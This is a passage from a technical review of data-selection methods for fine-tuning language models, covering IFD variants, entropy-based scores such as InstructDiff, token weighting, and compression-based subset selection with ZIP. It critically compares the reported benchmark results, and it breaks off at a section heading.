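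If the selected responses are longer, the trained model will probably write longer answers, which a judge can prefer for their length alone. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, report AlpacaEval results with and without a correction for length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the 10% of a pool with the highest IFD. In three comparisons with full-data training, the uncorrected win rate was higher every time, but the corrected rate was higher once and lower twice. In a fourth comparison, the full-data figures are identical to those for the other model, presumably because of a copying error. Length may therefore account for some of the original advantage on AlpacaEval, though apparently not in every pool.

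### Scoring with a much smaller model

IFD still requires two predictions for each pair, which is slow with a large model. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) skip the brief training and compute the perplexity ratio with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, while LLaMA2-7B, the model they then trained, took 161 minutes.

The GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B rankings had a correlation of 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, and 0.80 on WizardLM. They agreed less at the top of the ranking, which is the part used for selection. Between 24% and 42% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% were also in LLaMA2-7B's top 5%, which is well above the 5% expected by chance but still less than half.

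To compare the resulting models, the paper reports a winning score, which is the number of wins minus losses as a fraction of all comparisons, plus one. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as one trained on the full pool. With GPT-4 as the judge and 5% of Alpaca as the budget, the scores were:

| How the 5% was chosen | Winning score |
|---|---|
| IFD from LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.133 |
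| Random | 0.936 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.261 |

A random 5% did nearly as well as the whole pool, so random selection is the more informative baseline here. Selecting data with GPT-2 instead of LLaMA2-7B lost nearly half of IFD's advantage over that baseline. In direct comparisons, models trained on GPT-2's choices also lost more often than they won against those trained on LLaMA2-7B's, at all three budgets tested. *Superfiltering* attributes the difference to LLaMA2-7B scoring data for itself. Size alone doesn't explain it, because GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 1.064 at 5%, worse than the smallest GPT-2.

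Selecting examples helped less when the pool was cleaner. Human judges compared models trained on 5% of the data with models trained on all of it. For the original Alpaca, the models trained on less data won 50 comparisons and lost 32. With GPT-4's responses in the pool, they won 49 and lost 46. For a developer with a large, messy pool, GPT-2 is a first filter that needs little compute, and the results support scoring the remaining examples with the model that will train on them.

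### Which tokens count, and how stable is the score?

Most tokens in a response can be predicted from the ones before them. Once a response has mentioned a famous scientist and written "Albert", the next word is almost certainly "Einstein", whatever the instruction was. Fu and colleagues measured how much the instruction changed each token's log-probability. In the Alpaca pool with GPT-4's responses, the change was at most 0.01 nats for about 22% of tokens when scored with GPT-2 and about 28% when scored with two newer models.

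A response made entirely of such tokens would have an IFD near 0.99 and rank near the top, even though the instruction affects no part of it. T-SHIRT therefore leaves the least affected tokens out of the average. It ranks all response tokens in the pool by how much the instruction affects them, in either direction, and keeps a fixed share, such as the top 75%. It then computes the perplexity ratio over only those tokens and still selects examples with high values.

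That preference can, oddly, rank a response higher because the instruction made part of it less likely. In one ten-token response, the instruction raises the log-probability of five tokens by 0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its ordinary IFD is 0.82, but the score drops to 0.67 if only the five affected tokens count. In a second ten-token response, the instruction raises five tokens by 0.8 and lowers the other five by 0.4. All ten tokens count, so its score stays at 0.82 and it now ranks above the first. Such a mixture could indicate an unexpected but good answer, which a model could learn from, or an answer that is partly wrong.

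IFD also reacts to small changes in wording. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the score drops sharply when "mean" replaces "average" in an instruction that asks for the average of four numbers. T-SHIRT deals with this by scoring several copies of each pair, with small random noise added to the vectors that represent the tokens. It first shortlists the pairs whose copies have the highest average score, then keeps those whose scores vary least. Models trained on the selected 5% of the data beat models trained on all of it by up to 5.48 points on average over eight benchmarks. Fu and colleagues also report consistent gains over earlier selection methods, but the 5.48 points include any gain that plain IFD would have produced.

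Wang and colleagues make six altered copies of each instruction, two with typing errors, two with substituted words and two with irrelevant additions such as a random string of characters. They compute IFD for the original and all six copies and add up the results. LLaMA-7B trained on 5% of Alpaca selected this way had a benchmark average of 48.04, compared with 46.84 for plain IFD. The improvement was similar on WizardLM but only half a point for LLaMA2-7B with 5% of Alpaca. With up to 20% of Alpaca, neither method brought LLaMA-7B to the average it reached with the full dataset.

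These two methods treat unstable scores in opposite ways. If misspelling a word in an instruction stops it from helping predict the response, the altered copies get high ratios. Wang and colleagues count that in the pair's favour because the model needs practice with such instructions. T-SHIRT rejects pairs whose scores fluctuate, on the grounds that a score that depends on surface features is untrustworthy. Both groups report gains over plain IFD. This may be because each method averages several noisy measurements of the same pair, which would make the ranking more reliable whichever view of instability is right.

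### Does an example help with other examples?

IFD scores each pair in isolation, but training on a pair is meant to improve the model's responses to other instructions. Han and Huang test for this directly using in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For each candidate, they find related instructions in the pool, cluster them, and take the most complex from each cluster to form a set of test pairs. They then measure how far the IFD of these test pairs falls when the candidate appears in the prompt as a worked example. The candidate's score is the average fall, with more weight on the test pairs that resemble it least. The final selection skips any candidate too similar to one already chosen. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) also derives a score from differences in a model's responses during in-context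 learning.

At a budget of 10%, the models trained on these selections did about as well as those trained on high-IFD data. Across two pools and two base models, the new method's winning score was higher three times and lower once, never by more than 0.017. The diversity rules seem to provide that small advantage. When Han and Huang removed either rule, the winning score fell below plain IFD's in every case, although plain IFD has no diversity rule.

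The paper's abstract states that difficulty correlates negatively with this kind of influence on other examples, but its results show positive correlations of 0.39 on Alpaca with GPT-4's responses and 0.26 on WizardLM. Of the 10% of examples with the highest IFD, 10.1% in Alpaca and 14.4% in WizardLM were also in the top 10% for influence, where chance would give 10%. Two nearly unrelated selections can evidently train models of similar quality. A pool may contain many good subsets, so a score can lead to a good model without selecting the best examples or measuring what makes them good.

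### Predicting the instruction from the response

Examples can also be scored by how well the response predicts the instruction. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), a method for rewriting training pairs to suit a particular model, measures this with a reversed IFD. A low value is desirable because it means the model can easily infer the instruction from the response.

Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, build a selection method for machine-written code examples on the same idea. They argue that IFD fails on such data because a response may have a low probability either because the task is complex or because the model that wrote it made things up. Their score, reverse mutual information (RMI), is

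$$\text{RMI} = \log \text{PPL}(x) - \log \text{PPL}(x|y),$$

the information that the response gives about the instruction, per token of the instruction.

For true probabilities, PMI is the same in both directions, so RMI and IFD would differ only in which length they divide by, though that difference can be large. For example, a PMI of 60 nats between a 20-token instruction and a 300-token response is 0.2 nats per response token but 3 nats per instruction token. A language model's PMI estimates can also differ between the two directions, and V-information allows for this dependence on direction.

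Lei and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.252 between RMI and the logarithm of IFD, and concluded that the two capture different aspects of quality. A high IFD means the instruction gives little information about the response, so if both scores estimated that information well, they should correlate negatively. Length could explain the positive correlation. You can infer a lot about a task from a long program that solves it, but most of the program's tokens are predictable from earlier ones, so it can score high on both measures.

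The RMI ranking had problems at both ends. A request to convert a meaningless "gritty sulla matrix" scored 3.37, near the top, because the response repeated the invented terms before giving some generic code, which made the instruction easy to predict. At the low end, the message "Hi!", followed by an incoherent offer of help with Python, scored −0.13. Instructions that are predictable without the response can't score high, because the response can't reduce their surprisal by much. Lei and colleagues correct for this by sorting instructions into ten groups by perplexity and ranking only within each group. IFD has the equivalent problem with predictable responses, and the selection rules above don't correct for it.

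They tested different parts of this ranking on a pool of about 310,000 code examples, each time training on a quarter of the data. The measure was the percentage of problems solved on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+:

| Training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 72.56 | 59.52 |
| RMI, top quarter | 70.12 | 57.14 |
| RMI, second quarter | 72.56 | 58.47 |
| RMI, bottom quarter | 67.68 | 54.76 |
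| Random quarter | 69.51 | 57.67 |
| IFD, highest quarter below 1 | 66.46 | 54.76 |

The bottom quarter did clearly worse than random selection, but the top quarter did about as well as random, although Lei and colleagues conclude that both extremes are harmful. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the top two quarters differ by just four problems.

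To avoid choosing a band by hand, their final method scores every pair with two models and keeps those that rank much higher for the stronger model than for the weaker one. A high rank from the stronger model is supposed to show that the pair is valid, and a low rank from the weaker model is supposed to show that it is still challenging. On code, this did about as well as the second quarter. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it reached 91.6%, compared with 87.8% for a random quarter and 90.6% for the full pool. But two results cast doubt on this explanation. Choosing pairs that the weaker model ranked higher did better on MBPP+ (62.43 against 58.73), and the method also worked when the supposedly weaker model was the stronger coder.

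In these code experiments, IFD did worse than random selection on both benchmarks in the table and on a second code pool. This is what one would expect if many high ratios in a noisy code pool come from mismatched or invented material. On mathematics, the results were mixed. IFD scored 87.2% on MATH-500, against 87.8% for random selection, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 37.4% against 33.3%.

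### Checking the response first

For code, a developer can rule out many bad responses by running them. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity: Diversity-Aware Data Selection for Efficient Verilog Code Generation*, do this for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. GPT-4o writes a test for each of about 27,500 examples, and those that fail in a simulator are discarded. The method then applies IFD, with the usual cut-off at 1. It groups the remaining examples by topic and code structure, and selects those with the highest ratios from each group, in proportion to the group's size.

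These are the average percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on three Verilog benchmarks. The budget was 20% of the pool for Qwen2.5-Coder and 25% for the other two models:

| Model | Random | IFD alone | Random, from tested code | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.8 | 43.5 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.5 | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.7 |
| SeedCoder 8B | 45.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 48.9 |

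IFD alone beat random selection for two of the three models, which is better than it did in Lei and colleagues' code experiments. The Verilog pool had already passed a syntax check, so it may have contained fewer of the broken pairs that IFD wrongly rates as difficult. Testing the code before choosing at random scored about one point higher than random selection alone. The rest of the method, IFD and the grouping together, added another 2.5 to 4 points. The grouping probably matters, since IFD alone left 22 of the 100 groups with no examples.

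## What does the entropy of a model's predictions say about an example?

IFD compares two surprisals, so it depends on the tokens that a response contains. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability before the next token appears. Developers can rank examples by either, and the two rankings can differ a lot.

### Entropy and surprisal at one token

Suppose only two tokens can come next. If a model gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and whichever token follows has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The likely token has a surprisal of 0.01 bits and the unlikely one 6.6 bits.

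When entropy and surprisal are both low, the model gave most of the probability to one token and that token came next, as when a response completes a familiar name. Training on such a token changes the model little.

High entropy is harder to interpret. The next token may be an open choice, as when an instruction asks for a random number, or a fact that the model doesn't know, such as where a treaty was signed. Only the uncertainty about the treaty is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it, but both predictions could have the same entropy. (Some methods for choosing which response pairs to label try to tell these cases apart by comparing several reward models.)

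Low entropy with high surprisal means that the model was nearly sure of a different token. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call such tokens confident conflicts. They plotted entropy against probability for the tokens of an SFT dataset and of the model's own answers. Only the SFT data had a marked cluster of tokens with low entropy and low probability. This is expected because a model sampling its own text will pick a 1% token only about 1% of the time. Averaged over such text, surprisal equals entropy, so a gap between them indicates that the text came from somewhere else.

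Like a surprising preference label, a confident conflict may be an error or something the model hasn't learned yet. It may also just be an unusual choice of words, as in Diao and colleagues' illustration, where the model predicts "ball" and the training response has "truncated icosahedron".

Ranking whole responses by average entropy can hide tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions. Suppose the model splits its prediction 99 to 1 between two tokens at each position of a 100-token response, and the response contains the unlikely token at five positions. The average entropy is still 0.08 bits, so the response ranks among the most predictable, although its average surprisal is more than four times as high. A selector that keeps low-entropy responses therefore does not screen out confident conflicts.

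### Comparing a model before and after light training

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, score each example by how much its entropy changes when the model receives a little training. Their procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on a random 10% of the pool.
2. For every example, compute the average loss per response token under both models, and subtract the base model's loss from the copy's.
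3. Drop the 10% of examples with the largest values of this loss change and the 10% with the smallest.
4. For the rest, compute the entropy difference

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{base}}(x,y) - H_{\text{copy}}(x,y),$$

where each $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, averaged over the positions in the response.
5. Select the examples with the lowest $\Delta H$, up to 10% of the original pool.

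$\Delta H$ is positive if light training made the model more certain along this response, and negative if it made the model less certain. The developer needs the response to compute $\Delta H$, because each prediction depends on the response's earlier tokens. Su and colleagues call $\Delta H$ "differential entropy", but that term normally refers to the entropy of a continuous variable, $-\int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy$, which does not involve comparing two models.

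They tested the method on four pools of 10,000 examples each. Qwen2.5-7B trained on the mathematics pool, and LLaMA3-8B trained on the pools for general instructions (from Alpaca), medical questions and code. The alternatives included IFD and its GPT-2 version, Superfiltering. They also included ZIP, a method that favours subsets that compress poorly, and SelectIT, in which a language model rates the examples and takes its own uncertainty into account. Every selection was 10% of the pool, or 20% for code:

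| Training data | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.61 | 1.36 | 0.26 | 47.87 | 39.6 |
| Full pool | 27.05 | 8.15 | 1.70 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random | 25.80 | 5.44 | 2.18 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.04 | 9.20 | 2.12 | 49.81 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.65 | 7.25 | 2.51 | 42.43 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.83 | 9.72 | 1.54 | 50.50 | 39.7 |
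| Lowest entropy | 29.80 | 10.45 | 3.51 | 37.74 | 42.7 |
| Middle entropy | 23.96 | 7.44 | 2.36 | 47.31 | 41.4 |
| Highest entropy | 21.63 | 7.50 | 1.53 | 57.03 | 40.6 |
| Longest response | 18.78 | 11.04 | 2.91 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| Longest instruction | 24.51 | 5.47 | 2.02 | 50.62 | 41.0 |
| Longest instruction relative to response | 22.20 | 4.60 | 3.20 | 51.20 | 42.5 |
| Shortest instruction relative to response | 23.32 | 9.44 | 2.74 | 40.11 | 42.1 |
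| IFD | 21.99 | 10.75 | 2.29 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| Superfiltering | 25.31 | 12.08 | 2.61 | 38.29 | 39.4 |
| SelectIT | 24.35 | 7.84 | 2.34 | 42.96 | 44.4 |
| ZIP | 22.61 | 6.90 | 0.78 | 54.41 | 39.4 |
| InstructDiff | 31.63 | 12.09 | 2.84 | 56.42 | 45.1 |

The mathematics, medicine and code columns are averages over several benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

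InstructDiff was the only rule that beat both random selection and the full pool in every column. Su and colleagues also describe it as the best method in every domain, but its lead is clear in mathematics and narrow in code. On AlpacaEval it is only 0.01 ahead of Superfiltering, and on Arena-Hard three simple rules do better. In medicine, training on the examples with the highest entropy gave a slightly better model than InstructDiff did.

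How well most of the other scores work depends heavily on the domain. IFD nearly doubled random selection's result on AlpacaEval but did worse than random in mathematics, medicine and code. ZIP did well in medicine and badly in mathematics. Choosing the lowest-entropy examples was the best simple rule in mathematics, but in medicine it produced a model ten points worse than one with no fine-tuning.

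Perplexity separated good examples from bad ones less sharply than entropy did. In mathematics, the two ends of the perplexity ranking differed by about 4 points, compared with about 8 for entropy. A response can have high perplexity because its subject leaves many choices open or because a few tokens conflict with the model's confident predictions. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

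### How much of the gain comes from low entropy?

Entropy can't be negative, so $\Delta H$ can't exceed $H_{\text{base}}$. Any example with a very low base entropy must therefore have a low or negative $\Delta H$, so InstructDiff would probably choose many of the same examples as a plain low-entropy rule.

The scores fit this in some domains. In mathematics, InstructDiff beat random selection by 5.83 points, and simply choosing the lowest-entropy examples beat it by 4.00. The gains over random selection on AlpacaEval were 6.65 points for InstructDiff and 5.01 for the simpler rule, and in code they were 4.3 and 1.9.

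The loss filter in step 3 may account for much of what remains. When Su and colleagues left it out, the scores fell in all four domains:

| Selection rule | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy, no filter | 29.80 | 10.45 | 37.74 | 42.7 |
| Lowest entropy difference, no filter | 29.10 | 10.43 | 50.86 | 40.2 |
| Lowest entropy difference, with filter | 31.63 | 12.09 | 56.42 | 45.1 |

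Without the filter, the entropy difference did no better than plain entropy outside medicine, and in code it did slightly worse than random selection. The missing experiment is to apply the filter first and then rank by plain entropy. If that matched InstructDiff in mathematics, code and general instructions, a developer could use the second model only for filtering.

The medical results are the main reason to prefer the entropy difference over plain entropy. In medicine, plain entropy works only if the developer knows to select the highest values instead of the lowest, while InstructDiff used the same end of its ranking in every domain. Response length may partly explain this. The longest medical responses were almost as bad for training as the lowest-entropy ones, and per-token entropy tends to fall as a response goes on, so the two selections may overlap. The entropy difference had almost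 no correlation with length.

It is less clear why the filter helps so much. Cutting both extremes probably removes a lot of very short responses, because an average over two or three tokens varies far more than an average over two hundred. At one end, Su and colleagues discard an example about palindromes whose entire response is "a palindrome", on which the loss fell by 2.84 nats per token after light training. At the other end, they discard as too difficult an example that asks for the antonym of "early" and has the response "Late." The loss on that response rose by 4.14. They say that the filter removes redundant examples at the first end and incomprehensible ones at the second, but the antonym task can hardly have been incomprehensible to the model. More likely, the lightly trained copy had learned from other Alpaca examples to answer in full sentences, which made a bare word improbable.

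The margins may also be unreliable. In another table, Su and colleagues give a mathematics score of 27.93, rather than 31.63, for what appears to be the same set-up, with Qwen2.5-7B selecting its own training data. The difference is twice the method's lead over the plain low-entropy rule.

### Small changes or large decreases?

Su and colleagues describe the method as "selecting samples with minimal absolute entropy shifts", but the procedure takes those with the lowest signed values. If three examples have entropy differences of −0.40, −0.01 and 0.30, the method would select the one at −0.40, which has the largest absolute shift, rather than the one at −0.01, which has the smallest.

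The two rules select nearly the same examples for general instructions and medicine, where almost every example has a positive difference. In mathematics, about half the examples have a negative difference, so the lowest 10% are those on which the model's uncertainty rose most. The examples with the smallest absolute shifts are near the middle of that ranking. In every domain, the model that Su and colleagues trained on the middle 10% did worse than the one trained on the lowest 10%. These results count against the absolute-shift explanation, at least for mathematics.

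They also offer a separate explanation for each kind of task. They argue that training in mathematics should widen a model's range of solution paths, so the best examples raise its entropy ("cognitive expansion"). Training on general instructions should, in their view, settle the model on standard ways of answering, so entropy falls ("cognitive compression"). But $\Delta H$ measures uncertainty about the next token along a single solution. That uncertainty can rise because the model now splits its probability between two phrasings of the same step, even if it has no new route to the answer.

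Entropy also rose for code with LLaMA3-8B, which makes the choice of model a less likely cause of the contrast, even though only mathematics used Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody has shown that the rise in entropy itself makes an example useful. The examples with the largest rises could be useful for another reason, such as a low base entropy.

### Larger pools and borrowed scores

InstructDiff's advantage over random selection was smaller in larger pools. When Su and colleagues selected 10,000 mathematics examples from a pool of 100,000, InstructDiff scored 29.80, against 27.94 for random selection and 27.16 for the full pool. Its lead over random selection was 1.86 points, down from 5.83 in the smaller pool. For general instructions, its lead on the combined score fell from 3.66 points to 0.81 when the pool grew to 52,000. A random sample of several thousand examples already covers a pool fairly well,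 which leaves less for any score to add. Su and colleagues nevertheless claim that the efficiency gains grow with scale.

The lightly trained copy needs enough data to be useful. When it was trained on only 100 examples, the mathematics score was 25.03, slightly below that of random selection. The score rose to 31.63 with 1,000 examples, then fell to 31.22 with 2,000 and 29.59 with 5,000. Repeating the whole selection with the newly trained model in place of the copy raised the score to 32.89, and a third round raised it to 33.24.

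Smaller models from the same family could select data that worked better than a random selection. For Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics data selected with Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a score of 28.4, and data selected with Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 27.6. When the data was selected with a LLaMA model instead, the scores were 26.31 and 25.74, about the same as for random selection. Selections also overlapped more within a family. The 7B and 14B Qwen models shared more than 60% of their selections, while a Qwen and a LLaMA model shared only 15% to 20%.

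### Selecting tokens instead of examples

One response can contain predictable tokens, open choices and tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions, so some methods keep the whole example and adjust how much the model learns from each token. Two methods from 2026 use entropy to do this, but they reduce training on opposite kinds of token.

Diao and colleagues reduce it where entropy is low. They want to teach a model a new subject without damaging its other abilities, and they suspect confident conflicts of causing most of the damage. In a first test, they ignored the loss on tokens that were in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and the model lost almost none of its general ability. Their full method multiplies the loss on each token by

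$$\tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20},$$

the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

They trained three models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 19,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary SFT lowered the average over three general benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.0 points, and the weighted version lowered it by 1.0 to 3.9. The weighted version's mathematics scores were at most one point below those of ordinary SFT. Completely removing the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy worked much less well for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose mathematics score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6.

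As Diao and colleagues acknowledge, the weighting does little to correct a model's confident mistakes, because those mistakes have low entropy. This weakness matters for alignment data in particular, because developers often use such data to change what a model would confidently do, such as complying with a harmful request.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, instead stop the model from imitating tokens where entropy is high. They use a small SFT stage to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from its own successes. They argue that if SFT forces one continuation wherever several are possible, the model will later explore fewer solutions. Their method, EKSFT, finds the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and the 20% where the model has moved furthest from its starting point, measured by KL divergence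 (the cross-entropy between two distributions minus the entropy of the first). The two groups overlap, so the method excludes roughly 27% of tokens from imitation. On those tokens it adds terms to the loss that keep entropy up and divergence down.

The models trained on 3,000 mathematics solutions and then went through reinforcement learning on 43,000 other problems. The table gives averages over four competition benchmarks. "One attempt" is the average success rate of a single answer, and "32 attempts" is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries:

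| Model and training | One attempt, after SFT | 32 attempts, after SFT | One attempt, after both stages | 32 attempts, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 41.0 | 63.3 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary SFT | 39.1 | 70.4 | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, EKSFT | 43.1 | 71.8 | 51.1 | 78.3 |

EKSFT's gain seems to require both the masking and the added loss terms. When Liu, Sun and colleagues masked the same kinds of token but left out the added terms, Qwen3-4B averaged 39.4 on one attempt after SFT, which is worse than ordinary SFT, and Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3. Adding the terms to every token without masking gave 39.2 and 40.5. EKSFT also beat random masking by a wide margin, but the random version masked only 10% of tokens, so the test did not hold the amount of masking constant.

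Both groups justify their choice by the size of the gradients, and a single formula shows how both can have a point. For a token $y$, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

$$\sum_v q(v)^2 + 1 - 2q(y),$$

where $q(v)$ is the probability of each possible token $v$. In the two-token case, this is 0.0002 when the model expects a token with probability 0.99 and it comes, 0.5 when the prediction is 50/50, and 1.96 when the 1% token comes. Liu, Sun and colleagues compare uncertain predictions with confident correct ones, and find the uncertain ones more disruptive. Diao and colleagues compare uncertain predictions with confident conflicts, and find the conflicts more disruptive. Which tokens to spare then depends on whether the developer is more worried about losing varied answers or losing existing knowledge.

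### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, the relevant entropy is that of the outcome, success or failure. It is highest when the model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.5$ and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. *ThinkPrior* (2026) ranks problems by the chance that a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, because a common training algorithm, GRPO, learns only from differences within the group. With eight attempts, that chance is 0.992 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.337 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the variance $p(1-p)$ instead, which gives the same ranking as outcome entropy if $p$ is known exactly. Developers have to estimate $p$ from a few attempts, however, and a problem with no successes in eight may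 still be solvable. *sGPO* (2026) therefore keeps a sample of the problems that the model never solved, though it drops those with an estimated success rate above 0.75. Token entropy takes less computation to measure but is a less accurate substitute for outcome entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that failed attempts generally had higher token entropy than successful ones on the same problems, so high token entropy may point to problems that the model nearly always fails, where outcome entropy is close to zero.

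## How is the information in a whole subset measured?

PMI, IFD and entropy give each example a score that doesn't depend on the rest of the subset, so near-copies of one good answer can fill the top of the ranking. To avoid this, a developer needs a function that scores whole subsets and a way to find a good subset without trying every one.

### Marginal gain and greedy selection

Let $f(S)$ be the value of a subset $S$. The marginal gain of an example $v$ is the value it adds to what the developer already has:

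$$f(v\,|\,S) = f(S\cup\{v\}) - f(S).$$

This gain should be zero for an exact copy of an example in $S$. The function is submodular if an example's gain never rises as the subset grows, so that $f(v|A) \geq f(v|B)$ whenever $A$ is part of $B$ and $v$ is not in $B$. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example that coffee is worth less to someone who already has tea. But milk is worth more to someone who has coffee, and a function with such pairs is not submodular. Training examples may also complement each other, for instance when one defines a notation that another uses.

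Shannon entropy is submodular. If $f(S)$ is the joint entropy of the variables in $S$, adding $v$ increases it by $H(v|S)$, the uncertainty that remains about $v$ once the variables in $S$ are known. Knowing more variables never raises this uncertainty.

Greedy selection starts with an empty subset, adds the example with the largest marginal gain, recomputes the gains and repeats until the budget runs out. If $f$ is submodular, is zero for the empty subset and never falls when an example is added, the greedy subset has at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the value of the best subset of the same size. If the budget is $m$ examples, adding all $m$ examples of the best subset to the current subset would close the gap in value between the two. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of these examples alone sum to at least that gap, so at least one example would close at least $1/m$ of it. The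 greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step leaves at most $1-1/m$ of the gap, and $m$ steps leave at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original gap, which is less than $1/e$.

For certain classes of problem, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than this bound with a feasible (polynomial) number of evaluations, according to *Revisiting column subset selection through the lens of submodularity* (2026). Greedy selection often does much better than the bound in practice. But the bound applies only to $f$, and a model trained on a subset with a high $f$ can still be poor if $f$ measures the wrong thing.

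### Compressing the subset

A lossless compressor shortens text partly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so the compressed size of a subset roughly measures how much it contains apart from repetition. *Entropy Law* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a selection method called ZIP, which looks for a subset with a low compression ratio, the size before compression divided by the size after.

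If two 1,000-byte texts each compress to 500 bytes alone, their compressed size as a pair depends on how much they share. Near-copies might compress to 550 bytes together, a ratio of 3.6, so the second text adds only 50 bytes. Texts with little in common might compress to 950 bytes, a ratio of 2.1, so the second text adds 450. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* defines the information in one text about another as the number of bytes saved by compressing them together, which is 450 for the near-copies and 50 for the unrelated texts.

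ZIP repeats three stages until it reaches the budget:

1. Global selection: shortlist the 10,000 unselected examples with the lowest recorded ratios. At the start, these are the ratios of the examples on their own.
2. Coarse local selection: add each shortlisted example in turn to the subset chosen so far, compute the ratio of the whole, and record it as the example's new value. Keep the 200 lowest.
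3. Fine local selection: from those 200, build a batch of 100 by repeatedly adding whichever example gives the batch the lowest ratio. Then add the batch to the subset.

ZIP is a greedy method, but the 63% guarantee doesn't cover it, because it minimises a ratio and recomputes only part of the pool in each round. Yin and colleagues found that a short shortlist made ZIP behave like a ranking of individual examples, while a shortlist of 20,000 did worse than one of 10,000. They attribute the worse result to outdated values. The ratio of the selected subset tends to rise as the subset grows, so an example whose value was computed in an earlier round looks better than it is.

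ZIP scores data only by how well it compresses, without a quality rating or a language model. Random characters compress very badly, so ZIP would rank gibberish highly. It can only work on a pool that someone has already cleaned.

### The entropy law

Yin and colleagues justify ZIP with what they call the entropy law. They assume that a model's performance $Z$ depends on four properties of its training data: the compression ratio $R$, the training loss $L$ early in the first pass, the consistency $C$ of the data, and the average quality $Q$ of the examples,

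$$Z = f(R, L, C, Q).$$

The derivation also assumes that $R$ and $C$ determine the loss $L$, and that $C$ can be recovered from $R$ and $L$, which removes $C$ from the formula. If the selection methods being compared give about the same average quality $Q$, then $Q$ can be treated as constant, and $Z$ depends only on $R$ and $L$. If the consistency $C$ is also constant, $Z$ depends only on the ratio $R$, and the law predicts that performance falls as $R$ rises.

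This argument does not specify $f$. It identifies which variables matter if the assumptions hold, but the claim that a lower ratio is better is based on intuition and the experiments. The supporting curves are drawn through the results of half a dozen selection methods for each of two models, and the methods also differ in other ways, such as the length of the examples they choose.

Yin and colleagues also describe an industrial case in which a developer updated a training set four times. They report only the order of the results because the data are confidential. Performance improved while the ratio fell, but in the last version both the ratio and the early loss rose, and the trained model got worse. A more repetitive dataset is normally easier to learn, so a rise in both is a plausible sign that the data have become inconsistent. A developer could check for this before paying for a full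 training run.

### Does joint mutual information support the law?

The paper also offers an argument from mutual information. For two question–answer pairs, it states that $I(q_1q_2;a_1a_2)$ is smaller than $I(q_1;a_1)+I(q_2;a_2)$ whenever the questions are dependent. The proof silently assumes that each answer depends only on its own question. Under that assumption, the shortfall is

$$I(q_1;a_1)+I(q_2;a_2)-I(q_1q_2;a_1a_2) = H(a_1)+H(a_2)-H(a_1,a_2) = I(a_1;a_2),$$

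the information that the two answers share. Dependence between the questions is therefore not enough to cause a loss. Two arithmetic problems can use the same wording with different random numbers, and if their answers are independent, the pairs lose nothing by appearing together. A compressor would still count the shared wording as redundancy.

In this formula, the shortfall is largest when similar questions have answers that agree. The formula therefore doesn't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that a model learns less in total when those answers are inconsistent, though the conclusion may be true.

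Without the hidden assumption, the joint information can exceed the sum, because pairs can complement each other. Let $q_1$ be an encrypted random bit and $a_1$ the original bit, and let $q_2$ and $a_2$ both be the key. The encrypted bit alone gives no information about the original, and the key gives one bit about itself, so the sum is 1 bit. Together, the two questions determine both answers, so the joint information is 2 bits.

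### What ZIP achieved

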